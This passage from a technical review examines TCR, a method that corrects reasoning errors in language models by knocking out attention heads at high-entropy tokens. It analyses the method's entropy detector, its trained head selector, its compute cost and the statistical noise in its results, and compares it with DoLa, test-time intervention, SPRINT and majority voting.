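Compensation can also hide important heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-2-small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads normally write "Mary". Removing all three reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well caused damage 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. A search that removes one head at a time, like the one behind TCR, would tend to miss heads like these. The ep and cp lists may therefore contain only heads that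 the model can't easily replace, and the full set involved in an error could be larger.

### A correction or a lucky nudge?

These findings allow another reading of the knock-outs, in which the removed heads didn't cause the errors. Where a model makes an error, its probabilities are often split between two tokens. Zeroing an early head slightly changes how the model represents the text, which could be enough to change which token it picks. The candidate heads would then be those whose removal happened to switch the model to the correct token.

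The test on fresh samples can't show which reading is right, because we would expect the same result under either one. Models tend to be much more certain when they are correct, so a moderate disturbance would leave most correct predictions unchanged, while a wrong prediction can only stay wrong or become correct.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that a successful edit can be misleading about where a behavior is stored. They applied Inference-Time Intervention, the 2023 method for making models more truthful, to 16 of the 1,024 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model. The original edit worked far better on the selected heads than on random ones. But when they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of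 these heads matched fine-tuning the model for truthfulness, and none of the five had stood out as a place where truthfulness was stored.

This result doesn't transfer directly to TCR, because a trained edit is much more flexible than setting a head to zero, where the only choice is which head to knock out. But picking the best of 784 heads is still a search, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes the general point that a successful edit doesn't show that its location was necessary or even the best available.

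Removing heads at random can also improve reasoning. In *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025) zeroed heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as it judged whether statements followed from a set of premises. On one-step problems with five irrelevant premises, the model's accuracy was 61.1%. It rose to 64.7% without the 20 heads that best tracked logical validity, and to an average of 66.5% without 20 random heads. The random results varied by about five points, so the difference between 64.7% and 66.5% is not meaningful. Since removing random heads also raised accuracy, a gain from removing selected heads is weak evidence that those heads were at fault.

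Still, it is unlikely that almost any disturbance would correct the errors, which is the simplest version of the rival explanation. Li and colleagues scanned every head, and they single out only four for raising the right name by about 0.6. Discarding the model's original choice and drawing another token barely helped in the coin task and made multiplication worse. A trained choice among the candidate heads also did better than a random one. A milder version is still possible, in which disturbing certain early heads works well because so much depends on them. Removing some heads changes the output far more than removing others, and the scan didn't adjust for that.

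Better controls could separate the two readings:

| Test at error positions | If ep heads cause the error | If the disturbance does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Knock out other heads in the same layers that change the output equally | Few repairs | About as many repairs |
| Replace an ep head's output with its average | Most repairs remain | Repairs become rarer if the constant part mattered |
| Copy an ep head's output from a failed case into a similar correct one | The same error appears | No particular error appears |
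| Remove an ep head but hold the cp heads at their earlier outputs | The right token stays low | The right token can still rise |

Random heads are a common control, but the comparison has to be closely matched. Ma and colleagues found that the heads linked to a skill usually mattered more than random ones. For calculation questions in Llama3.2-3B, however, the random heads mattered more, since 70% of answers stayed close to the originals without them, compared with 80% without the selected heads.

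Gong and colleagues used a stricter version in their study of backup heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to the task and how far they shifted the output. Removing the real set exposed the backups with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The matched sets averaged 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much their removal disturbed the model.

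The last test in the table most directly checks the central claim, that ep heads suppress a correct process which is otherwise intact. Gong and colleagues ran a similar test by removing the three main heads and freezing the backups at their original outputs. The model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, which showed that the backups had been maintaining it. If freezing the cp heads likewise prevented the repair of a coin error, that would be strong evidence that removing an ep head works by ending its suppression of the cp heads.

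## How does TCR decide when to act and which head to switch off?

To correct an error as it happens, TCR needs a sign that the model is about to go wrong and a way to choose which head to knock out, both without access to the right answer. It doesn't need an explanation of why the knock-out works. TCR uses the spread of the model's probabilities as the sign, and a small trained classifier, the head selector, chooses the head.

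For each new token, the procedure of Li and colleagues is:

1. Run the model normally and compute the entropy of its probabilities for the next token.
2. If the entropy is 0.3 or less, keep the token the model picked and go on to the next one.
3. If it is higher, give the text so far to the selector, which scores every candidate head. Take the three heads with the highest scores.
4. Run the model three more times on the same text, each time with one of those heads switched off.
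5. Write the token that most of the three runs give, then continue with all the heads active.

The vote offers some protection against a bad choice of head. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two of the candidate heads are also basic heads in the coin task. If the selector includes one of them, the other two runs can outvote that run. If all three runs give different tokens, the software needs a tie-breaking rule, such as following the selector's first choice.

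### Measuring uncertainty

Entropy is a single number for how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ_t p_t · ln(p_t)

Here p_t is the probability of token t, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and 0.693 if two tokens have half each. The second figure assumes natural logarithms, the default in machine-learning software, because Li and colleagues don't state the base.

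Suppose the model is choosing between two names. A 90/10 split triggers a correction and a 93/7 split does not:

90/10: 0.90 × 0.1054 + 0.10 × 2.3026 = 0.325

93/7: 0.93 × 0.0726 + 0.07 × 2.6593 = 0.254

When two tokens share all the probability, the entropy threshold corresponds to a split of about 91% to 9%, so TCR intervenes even when the model strongly favours one token. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If the top token has 93% and seven others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.390, which is above the threshold, so TCR acts even though the top token has more than 91%.

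Near the threshold, the model always picks its most likely token. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with top-p set to 0.8, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches 80%. A token with a probability of 90% is then the only one the model can pick. If that token is the wrong name, rerunning the unedited model from the same point will produce the same error.

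Another setting, temperature, could change the entropy itself. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens a 90/10 split to about 96/4, with an entropy of 0.17. Their formula uses the model's own probabilities, so anyone reusing the 0.3 threshold would need to measure entropy at the same stage.

### How many errors does the threshold miss?

Li and colleagues measured entropy at the places where key errors occur, averaging over 100 right tokens and 100 wrong ones for each task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was more uncertain when it was wrong, but every one of its averages for wrong tokens is below 0.3. The last column of the table follows from the averages by arithmetic:

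| Task | Average entropy, right tokens | Average entropy, wrong tokens | Most wrong tokens that could exceed 0.3, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip parity | 0.000 | 0.097 | 32 |
| Multiplication | 0.000 | 0.200 | 66 |
| Last-letter concatenation | 0.035 | 0.230 | 76 |
| Folder navigation | 0.000 | 0.241 | 80 |
| Chained addition and subtraction | 0.000 | 0.178 | 59 |
| Object counting | 0.000 | 0.192 | 64 |
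| Counting students | 0.006 | 0.073 | 24 |

TCR may still act on some errors when their average entropy is below the threshold. On the coin task, all 100 wrong names could have an entropy of 0.097, a split of about 98 to 2, and TCR would act on none of them. The average would be the same if 14 were even splits, with an entropy of 0.693, and the other 86 had an entropy of zero, but TCR would then act on the 14.

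Because entropy can't be negative, the average limits how many of the 100 wrong names could have had an entropy above the 0.3 threshold. If 33 had, they alone would push the average over 0.099, so at least 68 must have been at or below the threshold. About 42% of the 50-event chains first go wrong at a name, so if the sample is typical, the detector could catch that first error in at most about 13% of chains. Reaching this limit would require all the errors it caught to have an entropy just above 0.3. If their entropy averaged 0.5 instead, the detector would catch fewer than 20 of the 100 wrong names.

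Entropy tends to be very uneven across tokens. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total, while a few transition words contributed most of it. These figures cover all the tokens in a chain of reasoning, not just the wrong ones. If wrong tokens follow a similar pattern, TCR catches some errors with entropies well above 0.3 and misses many with entropies near zero. A histogram of the 100 values for each task would show whether they do.

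A fixed threshold also suits some models better than others. Phi-3's averages for wrong tokens range from 0.348 to 0.694, all above the threshold, while those for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct range from 0.139 to 0.266, all below it. Qwen3-8B's averages are above it on two tasks and below it on five. In last-letter concatenation, Qwen3-8B's average rounds to 0.000 for both wrong and right tokens, so none of the 100 errors could have triggered a correction.

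### Would a lower threshold help?

Lowering the threshold would catch more errors but could also interrupt the model more often when it is right. It seems the threshold could be lowered for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On five of the seven tasks, the average entropy of right tokens rounds to 0.000. With 100 samples, this means every sample had an entropy below 0.05, so a threshold of 0.05 would have caused no false alarms among them. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, or one or two false alarms among the 50 names in a long coin problem.

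Phi-3 leaves much less room to lower the threshold. Its correct tokens average 0.107 in multiplication and 0.152 in last-letter concatenation, so a low threshold would trigger many needless corrections. Li and colleagues used 0.3 for all four of their main models and 0.4 in a separate test on a reasoning model. Their control experiments varied how a head was chosen but not the threshold.

These measurements cover only the places where key errors occur, whereas TCR checks every token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that the highest-entropy tokens in a chain of thought usually connect one part of the reasoning to the next, while parts of mathematical expressions, pieces of code and word endings tended to have low entropy. As a result, an entropy detector may flag a harmless choice between "so" and "therefore" and miss a wrong digit. The worked examples in Li and colleagues' prompts reduce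 this problem by fixing the wording of each line. Free-form answers would probably cause more false alarms.

A false alarm doesn't necessarily cause an error. In the earlier test on 300 correct predictions, the correct token's probability stayed high after a knock-out, so the vote should usually return the token the model had already chosen. A false alarm still takes as much computing time as a useful correction.

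Entropy is only a moderate guide to errors in more varied problems. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, *REWIND* (2026) reports that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher average token entropy across the whole answer than a randomly chosen right one 74.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Models can also be wrong when entropy is low, as in the long wrong solutions that *AlphaDiana* (2026) describes.

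Li and colleagues deliberately kept their detector simple because they treat detection as a separate problem from correction, and one that others have already studied extensively. To measure the correction step alone, they also ran TCR-gold, a version in which an oracle detector supplies the exact location of each error.

### Training the head selector

Li and colleagues built the selector from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, and gave it a new output layer with one score for each candidate head. The selector has to predict which knock-out would help using only the text of the problem and the answer so far. It doesn't receive the main model's internal activity or the token that the main model was about to write.

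They trained the selector with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W_new = W + (α/r) · B · A

B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and r is the dimension they share. Here r = 16, so adapting a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix means training 32,000 numbers instead of a million. The constant α, set to 32, scales the correction. Li and colleagues put adapters on the query, key, value and output matrices of the selector's own attention heads and trained them for three passes through the data.

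The training data came from the five tasks used to find the candidate heads. About 20,000 instances of each task were sampled, and the errors of the key types were collected. Each candidate head was tested on every error and given a 1 if removing it produced the right token and a 0 if not. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has eight candidate heads, so each of its errors has a label made up of eight such values. 500 errors were set aside for testing, and the rest were used for training.

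They also dropped the errors that no candidate could fix, which they describe as a small part of the data. This makes sense for training because these errors have no correct label. But it inflates the selector's score on these tasks, where switching off its chosen head fixed 79.6% of the test errors for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 53.4% on held-out tasks. The training set also contained no correct predictions, so the selector cannot signal a false alarm and always ranks the heads, even when it would be best to leave them all on.

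Training the main model to choose the heads worked less well. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the selector, its average accuracy on the seven tasks fell by 7.2 points, which they attribute to the model losing earlier abilities. Freezing its weights and training only a new output layer avoided this, but raised accuracy less than half as much as TCR did.

### From scores to a vote

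Let s_k be the selector's score for head k, and let y_k be 1 if removing that head fixes the error and 0 otherwise. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln( Σ_k y_k · e^(s_k) / Σ_k e^(s_k) )

The fraction is the total softmax probability that the selector gives to the working heads. The loss is near 0 when this total is close to 1, and it grows as the selector gives more probability to heads that don't work.

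As an illustration with invented scores, take the error in which the model gives "Alexander" a probability of 0.80 and "Matthew" 0.15. Even if a single other token has the remaining 0.05, the entropy is 0.61, so TCR asks the selector for a ranking:

| Head | Score | Probability | Token when the head is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 7 | 2.0 | 0.377 | Matthew |
| Layer 0, head 1 | 1.5 | 0.229 | Matthew |
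| Layer 3, head 22 | 1.0 | 0.139 | Alexander |
| Each of the other five | 0.0 | 0.051 | Not tested |

"Matthew" wins by two votes to one, and the model continues from the right name. If this were a training example and only the first two heads corrected the error when switched off, the loss would be −ln(0.377 + 0.229), or about 0.50.

A selector can bring the loss close to 0 by giving nearly all the probability to one head that fixes the error, but the vote normally needs two such heads. If head 7 of layer 0 were the only candidate that fixed the error, the selector could correctly rank it first, and the other two runs could still outvote it by returning "Alexander".

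Choosing a candidate head at random fixed 42.3% of the test errors from the five training tasks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so on average 3.4 of the eight candidates worked for each error. In the other three models, random choice succeeded 21% to 24% of the time, so on average only about two of the nine or ten candidates worked. Many errors in those models probably have just one working head.

Binary cross-entropy treats each head as a separate yes-or-no question. It would encourage the selector to find every working head, which seems a better match for the vote. Li and colleagues tried it and two other losses, and the one described above generalized best. However, they measured whether a single head drawn according to the selector's probabilities worked, and the ranking of the losses might change if they compared the results of the three-way vote.

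### What does a correction cost?

Li and colleagues call TCR lightweight but give no timings. How much time TCR adds depends largely on whether a knock-out during generation applies to the whole text or only to the newest token, which they don't specify.

Language-model software normally saves the keys and values that each layer has computed for earlier tokens, so a forward pass needs to process only the newest token. If TCR removes a head at every position in the text, as Li and colleagues did in their search for ep heads, most of the saved keys and values are no longer valid. Removing a head in layer 0 changes the keys and values in all 27 layers above it. Removing a head in a later layer invalidates fewer of them, but the candidates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are all in layers 0, 1 and 3.

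If that reading, inferred from the search method, is right, the model must process almost the entire text again for each vote. With 1,000 tokens of problem and answer so far, the three votes in a correction would involve about 3,000 token positions, compared with one for an ordinary step. The delay would be much shorter than writing 3,000 tokens would take, because the hardware can process existing text in parallel and could also handle the three votes as one batch. After the vote, the model could resume from its original saved context.

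Applying the knock-out only at the newest token would take far less compute, since the three votes would need about as much as three ordinary steps. But this differs from the edit used to identify the heads. If a head contributes to the error while the model is reading the list of names, removing it only when the model writes a name would leave its earlier effect in the saved context. The selector's labels might then be wrong too, assuming Li and colleagues made them with knock-outs at every position.

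Switching heads off adds little time. *CRAFT* (2026) skipped selected heads in two vision-language models with 4 billion parameters and measured a delay of 0.48% with six heads in one model and 7.11% with ten in the other, although each figure comes from a single test case. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) describes a method that chooses one set of heads in advance and switches them off for every input, so it needs no detector, selector or repeated passes. The paper calls the added overhead negligible. TCR's overhead at each correction comes from running the selector and the three votes, so the total depends on how often the entropy exceeds 0.3.

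Before TCR can correct anything, each new model also needs its own search for ep heads, list of candidates and selector. Sampling 20,000 instances for each of five tasks means running the model on about 100,000 problems, and labelling each error takes another eight to ten knock-out runs. The procedure also requires tasks where software can find the wrong token and supply the right one, as it can when every answer follows the same template.

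## How much accuracy does switching off heads recover?

TCR raised the average accuracy of every model Li and colleagues tested, by 1.6 to 6.8 points. Each model answered 100 problems from each of seven tasks. Most of the problems were long, such as coin problems with 50 events, and Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct got harder versions of some tasks. The researchers averaged the scores over three random seeds, which control the random draws used to pick tokens. They left out a few invalid answers, such as those that gave a result without reasoning.

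| Model | Unedited | TCR | TCR-gold | Failures removed by TCR | Failures removed by TCR-gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% | 12% | 34% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% | 7% | 14% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% | 8% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 60.1% | 64.5% | 69.2% | 11% | 23% |

The last two columns follow from the others by arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct originally failed on 58.3% of the problems, and TCR's gain of 6.8 points is 12% of that. These are net figures, since TCR may also have spoiled some answers that were right. (The seven task scores for TCR-gold in this model average 60.9%, slightly less than the printed 61.3%, which would lower its share from 34% to 33%.)

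The gap between TCR and TCR-gold, the oracle version, shows how much accuracy is lost by using the entropy detector. TCR achieved 55% of TCR-gold's gain in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, 51% in Phi-3, 49% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 35% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 29% in Qwen3-8B. The average entropies of wrong tokens are above the 0.3 threshold in Phi-3 and mostly below it in Qwen3-8B, which is consistent with TCR achieving a larger share of the gain in Phi-3. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct doesn't fit this pattern, because it has the largest share even though all its averages are below the threshold.

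Better detection would fix only some of the failures. Even when the oracle gave the location of every error, about two-thirds or more of the failures remained in every model.

### Results on the five training tasks

Each cell below gives accuracy in percent for the unedited model, TCR and TCR-gold, in that order. The table leaves out the two held-out tasks, object counting and counting students.

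| Model | Coin-flip parity | Multiplication | Last-letter concatenation | Folder navigation | Addition and subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.3 / 60.4 / 81.2 | 43.0 / 48.2 / 58.3 | 11.7 / 16.2 / 23.0 | 56.8 / 66.6 / 71.3 | 39.2 / 46.0 / 62.0 |
| Phi-3 | 51.2 / 55.8 / 65.2 | 8.1 / 11.5 / 15.8 | 53.1 / 56.1 / 59.6 | 9.2 / 11.2 / 20.3 | 1.0 / 4.0 / 4.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 70.0 / 82.0 / 88.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 81.0 / 82.3 / 90.7 | 15.2 / 28.2 / 32.7 | 22.9 / 39.4 / 47.0 |
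| Qwen3-8B | 98.7 / 100 / 100 | 24.7 / 29.3 / 47.1 | 67.5 / 68.0 / 71.0 | 96.9 / 97.0 / 99.0 | 92.7 / 93.6 / 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 74.4 / 79.0 / 87.7 | 32.3 / 37.4 / 41.5 | 43.3 / 45.0 / 48.6 | 89.9 / 94.3 / 96.0 | 60.5 / 66.0 / 69.8 |

The accuracy gains from TCR vary widely. The largest was 16.5 points, for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on addition and subtraction. The same model got no multiplication problems right with or without TCR.

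On the coin task, TCR removed 40% of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's failures, compared with 23% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's. Where the errors occur may explain some of the difference. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct usually fails when it copies the final state into its conclusion, and no later step can undo a repair made there. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct usually goes wrong at a name, so a repaired chain often still has many events to process and can fail again.

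TCR improved accuracy on last-letter concatenation by only 0.5 to 4.5 points. The gain was smallest for Qwen3-8B, whose errors on this task almost never trigger the detector.

### Fewer errors at each step

The share of step errors that TCR removes can be larger than the share of failures. Under the earlier assumption of independent, equally reliable hops, the reductions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 50-event coin task are

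TCR: 1 − ln(0.604)/ln(0.483) = 0.31

TCR-gold: 1 − ln(0.812)/ln(0.483) = 0.71

TCR reduced the error rate per hop from 1.45% to 1.00%, or by about 31%. TCR-gold, the oracle version, reduced it to 0.42%, or by about 71%.

As before, this treats the score as the share of chains without a mistake, but Li and colleagues don't say whether they marked the whole chain or just the final answer. If they marked only the answer, and a flawed chain ends on the correct side half the time, then

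accuracy = c + (1 − c)/2

where c is the share of flawless chains. TCR's 60.4% would mean that only 21% of its chains were flawless, and TCR-gold's 81.2% would mean 62%. The original 48.3%, no better than guessing, would give no error rate to compare them with.

Addition and subtraction is a safer example because a flawed calculation rarely ends on the right number. Computed as before, the reduction in step errors on these 50-number problems was 17% for TCR and 49% for TCR-gold.

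Fixing wrong names can hardly account for the whole gain on the coin task. Accuracy rose by 12.1 points, but the average entropies imply that the detector could catch a first wrong name in at most about 13% of chains. Name repairs alone could produce that gain only if TCR caught nearly every error it could, corrected almost all of them, and hardly any of the repaired chains failed later. More likely, some of the gain came from changes at other tokens or from chance.

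### How much of the gain could be chance?

A score on 100 problems is only an estimate of how a model would do on all problems of that kind. The usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/100)

Here p is the accuracy. At 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so the choice of problems could easily make a score 5 points too high or too low.

Running the same problems with new seeds removes only part of this uncertainty. Let π be the probability that the model solves a given problem. After three runs on the same problems, the standard error is

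SE = √((V + A/3)/100)

where V is the variance of π across problems and A is the average of π(1 − π). If π is 0.5 for every problem, three runs reduce the standard error from 5.0 points to 2.9. If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, the extra runs don't help at all and the standard error stays at 5.0. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

Li and colleagues give no error bars for their main results, but they measured the unedited models twice. On problems of the same length, the unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher in the TCR experiment than in the earlier error analysis, by 2.1 points on the coin task, 3.0 on multiplication and 3.8 on folder navigation. By comparison, TCR's gain on multiplication was only 5.2 points.

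Testing both versions on the same problems makes the comparison more precise, because hard problems count against both. The standard error then depends on how many answers changed. Suppose that in a single run on 100 coin problems, TCR repairs 12 answers and spoils none. The gain is 12 points with a standard error of about 3.2. If it repairs 20 and spoils 8, the gain is the same but the standard error is 5.2. Li and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, so readers can't tell which case is closer to their results.

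Averages over seven tasks are less noisy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average gain of 6.8 points is probably real, because its standard error would be about 2.5 points even if the two versions answered unrelated sets of problems and the extra seeds made no difference. For Qwen3-8B, the gain and its standard error are both about 1.6 points, so chance could easily explain the result.

The consistency of the gains is more convincing than any single gain. In 35 comparisons, covering five models on seven tasks, TCR raised accuracy in 33, left it at zero in one, and lowered it by a point in one. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since different models may have answered the same problems, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a one-sided result.

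### Do simpler methods work as well?

Even if the gains are real, the choice of heads might not explain all of them. Li and colleagues tested several simpler methods, starting with DoLa, an existing technique for reducing factual errors. DoLa compares the token scores from the last layer with scores computed from an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose scores have risen. It doesn't edit any heads.

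DoLa raised the seven-task average by 0.9 points in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and lowered it by 0.4 to 7.7 points in the other four models. It did much better on one task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's coin problems, where it reached 58.1%, 2.3 points below TCR. Most of TCR's gain on that task was therefore possible without editing any heads.

The comparison may be unfair to DoLa, because Li and colleagues ran it with a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared in the text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct normally ran with a much weaker penalty of 1.05. Correct answers to these problems have to repeat names, numbers and whole phrases, so the stronger penalty may have caused some of the errors. Running the unedited models with the same penalty would show how many. Li and colleagues chose this setting after trying several, and it is also the recommended setting for long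 answers. They say they included DoLa to show that methods for reducing factual errors may not help with long reasoning, not to prove that TCR is the best method available.

Deleting the model's original token and drawing another barely helped on the coin task, made multiplication worse, and substantially reduced accuracy in folder navigation. Li and colleagues don't specify whether the entropy threshold triggered these changes. If it did, the result isn't surprising, because deleting the original token changes the token at every false alarm, whereas TCR's vote can return the model's original choice.

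Combining this method with the oracle would be a tougher test. An oracle that points to an error also reveals that the model's chosen token is wrong. In the sample of coin errors the researchers examined, late heads often ranked the right name near the top, so taking the model's next choice might correct many errors. Comparing the result with TCR-gold would show how much the knock-outs add to the information from the oracle.

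Li and colleagues also replaced the trained selector with a random one. Both TCR and TCR-gold did better with the trained selector on the coin, multiplication and folder tasks, though they show this only in a chart. The random selector presumably chose from the short list of candidate heads, as in their earlier test. If so, the experiment supports training a selector but provides little evidence about whether the list contains the right heads. Choosing randomly from all 784 heads would test that.

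An even simpler control would keep all the heads on and write the model's most likely token whenever entropy exceeds 0.3. TCR replaces a random draw with a vote at these points, which might prevent some errors even if the choice of heads didn't matter. Avoiding the random draw probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because the model usually favoured the wrong token in the ten coin errors examined closely. But the control would take very little compute to run.

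### Training the model on the same errors

The selector's training data could also be used to improve the main model directly. Besides the two attempts to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct its own head selector, Li and colleagues trained it to write the correct token wherever it had made a key error.

| Method | Coin-flip parity | Multiplication | Last-letter concatenation | Folder navigation | Addition and subtraction | Change in seven-task average |
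|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the whole model to choose heads | 49.5% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 48.3% | 30.2% | −7.2 points |
| Freeze the model and train a new output layer to choose heads | 50.3% | 45.0% | 13.5% | 63.6% | 44.8% | +2.8 points |
| Train the model to write the correct tokens | 56.2% | 43.7% | 12.2% | 59.5% | 44.0% | +2.2 points |
| TCR | 60.4% | 48.2% | 16.2% | 66.6% | 46.0% | +6.8 points |

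Training the model only to write the correct tokens raised accuracy by 7.9 points on the coin task but by less than a point on multiplication and last-letter concatenation. TCR did better on all five tasks, so this training did not make head edits unnecessary.

This was a narrow form of fine-tuning, however. The training data covered only places where the model had made a key error, so the model practised changing its answer but never practised leaving a correct one alone. Developers would more often train on complete correct solutions, and software can generate as many of those as needed for these tasks. TCR's advantage therefore doesn't show that head edits are better than fine-tuning in general. (LoFiT, which trains adjustments to selected heads, reached 55.8% at best on the coin task.)

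### Acting on uncertain tokens without editing heads

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, describe Minimal Test-Time Intervention, which also uses an entropy threshold but leaves the heads alone. When the model is uncertain, the software temporarily adds the words "OUTPUT ERROR" to the end of the text and computes a second set of probabilities. It then moves the model's original probabilities away from the second set:

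ln(new p) = 1.5 · ln(p) − 0.5 · ln(q) + constant

Here p is a token's original probability and q is its probability after the added words. Suppose the model gives a wrong token 55% and the right one 45%, and the added words change this to 75% and 25%. The formula then gives the wrong token about 44% and the right one 56%. The method needs no training and no search for heads. It also reuses the saved keys and values for the existing text, so each correction processes only two extra tokens.

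Switching off heads raised the average score of DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, from 61.7% to 71.0% on a set of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming tests. The method acted on 21.8% of the tokens. About a third of the gain came from GPQA-Diamond, a science test on which the unedited model kept repeating itself and scored only 29.3%. In these runs the model always picked its most likely token, which can cause such loops. With the same threshold of 0.5, Qwen3-8B gained 3.4 points and Qwen3-14B gained 3.0.

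Yang and colleagues also tested the method on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and averaged eight runs with random sampling. Scores varied erratically with the threshold. DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 54.2% unedited, 51.7% with a threshold of 0.5 and 62.9% with a threshold of 1.0. Ling-mini-2.0 gained five points even when the method acted on only 0.01% of its tokens, so much of the variation is probably noise, and choosing the best threshold after seeing the scores would exaggerate the benefit.

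In one of their control experiments, they replaced "OUTPUT ERROR" with an irrelevant word such as "apple", and accuracy still rose above the unedited model's, though by less. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from simply disturbing the model's predictions at uncertain points, which is also the alternative explanation for TCR's repairs.

The method added little computing time. Qwen3-14B took 4,547 seconds to complete five test sets without the method, 5,289 seconds with a threshold of 0.5, and 4,551 seconds with a threshold of 1.0. At the 1.0 threshold, its accuracy rose from 78.3% to 80.7%. Yang and colleagues didn't test the long counting and calculation problems used for TCR, so their gains and TCR's aren't directly comparable. Running both methods on the same problems, with the same threshold, would show what the heads contribute.

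### Switching off a different head for each answer

Removing heads can also produce a variety of answers to choose from. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) introduces SPRINT, which generates several answers to the same question, switching off a different head for the whole of each answer. Like TCR, SPRINT learns which heads to remove. During training, it places questions and heads in a shared space so that each question is near the heads whose removal led to a correct answer. For a new question, it removes the nearest heads, one per answer.

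On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, SPRINT was tested with MATH500 and GSM8K. It did better than both ordinary random sampling and removing heads at random for nearly every number of answers per problem, and its advantage was greatest with one to four answers.

The measure was Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of the N answers is correct. It assumes an oracle picks out the correct answer, so it can be much higher than the accuracy a user would get. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, five independent attempts will include a correct answer 83% of the time, but the user still has to identify it. SPRINT's scores can therefore be compared with TCR's only when N is 1.

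Before building SPRINT, Nguyen and colleagues removed heads one at a time from four models. Removing one head in layer 15 of the small mathematics model raised its accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16%. MATH500 has only 38 such problems, so the gain was at most six answers. The result also stood out from a search over 48 heads and seven subjects, which would usually produce some large gains by chance.

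The harm from removing the wrong head was much clearer. In all three Qwen models tested, switching off head 3 of layer 0 for the whole answer reduced accuracy to almost zero. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this fits the head's role as a basic head in the coin task, although the head is also one of TCR's candidates.

### Would a majority vote do better?

Majority voting, a simple alternative to all these methods, samples several complete answers from the unedited model and returns the most common final result. Li and colleagues don't compare TCR with majority voting, and there appears to be no published comparison at equal compute. Yang and colleagues compared their method with five others, none of which was majority voting.

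For a rough estimate of what voting could achieve, suppose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a 39.2% chance of solving each addition problem, its attempts are independent, and no two wrong answers are ever the same. If ties are broken at random, a vote over three answers would be right 48.5% of the time and a vote over five about 70%, compared with 46.0% for TCR and 62.0% for TCR-gold. Real voting would do worse, because some problems are harder than others and the same mistake can produce the same wrong answer several times. If the three seeds covered the same problems, Li and colleagues could calculate the accuracy of a three-way vote from their existing runs.

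The coin task has only two possible answers, so voting helps only if a single attempt is right more than half the time. Voting would not help Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which got 48.3%. For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, which got 70.0%, voting over three independent answers would reach 78.4%, and over five, 83.7%, again assuming all the problems are equally hard. TCR reached 82.0%.

Extra attempts may not be enough on longer problems. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong et al. (2026) studied models that plan shortest paths. Using more compute for each answer improved the models' performance but did not fix their failures on longer problems.

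TCR and voting would also tend to fix many of the same errors, because TCR acts where the model is uncertain, which is where a second attempt is most likely to differ. If voting recovered as much accuracy for the same compute, there would be little practical reason to search for heads and train a selector for each new model.

TCR could still have an advantage when the model gives a wrong token a high probability but is uncertain enough to trigger a correction. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's sampling settings would make new attempts repeat that error, so a fair test would also include voting with settings that allow more variety.

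The number of votes that TCR's compute could produce instead depends on how its knock-outs work. If they apply to the whole text, ten corrections made after 1,000 tokens take about as much arithmetic as writing 30 extra answers of that length. If they apply only to the newest token, ten corrections add about 3% to the arithmetic for one such answer, plus the arithmetic for running the selector. Together, these additions take less compute than writing one more answer.

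## What other edits to a few heads have been tried, and do they work better?

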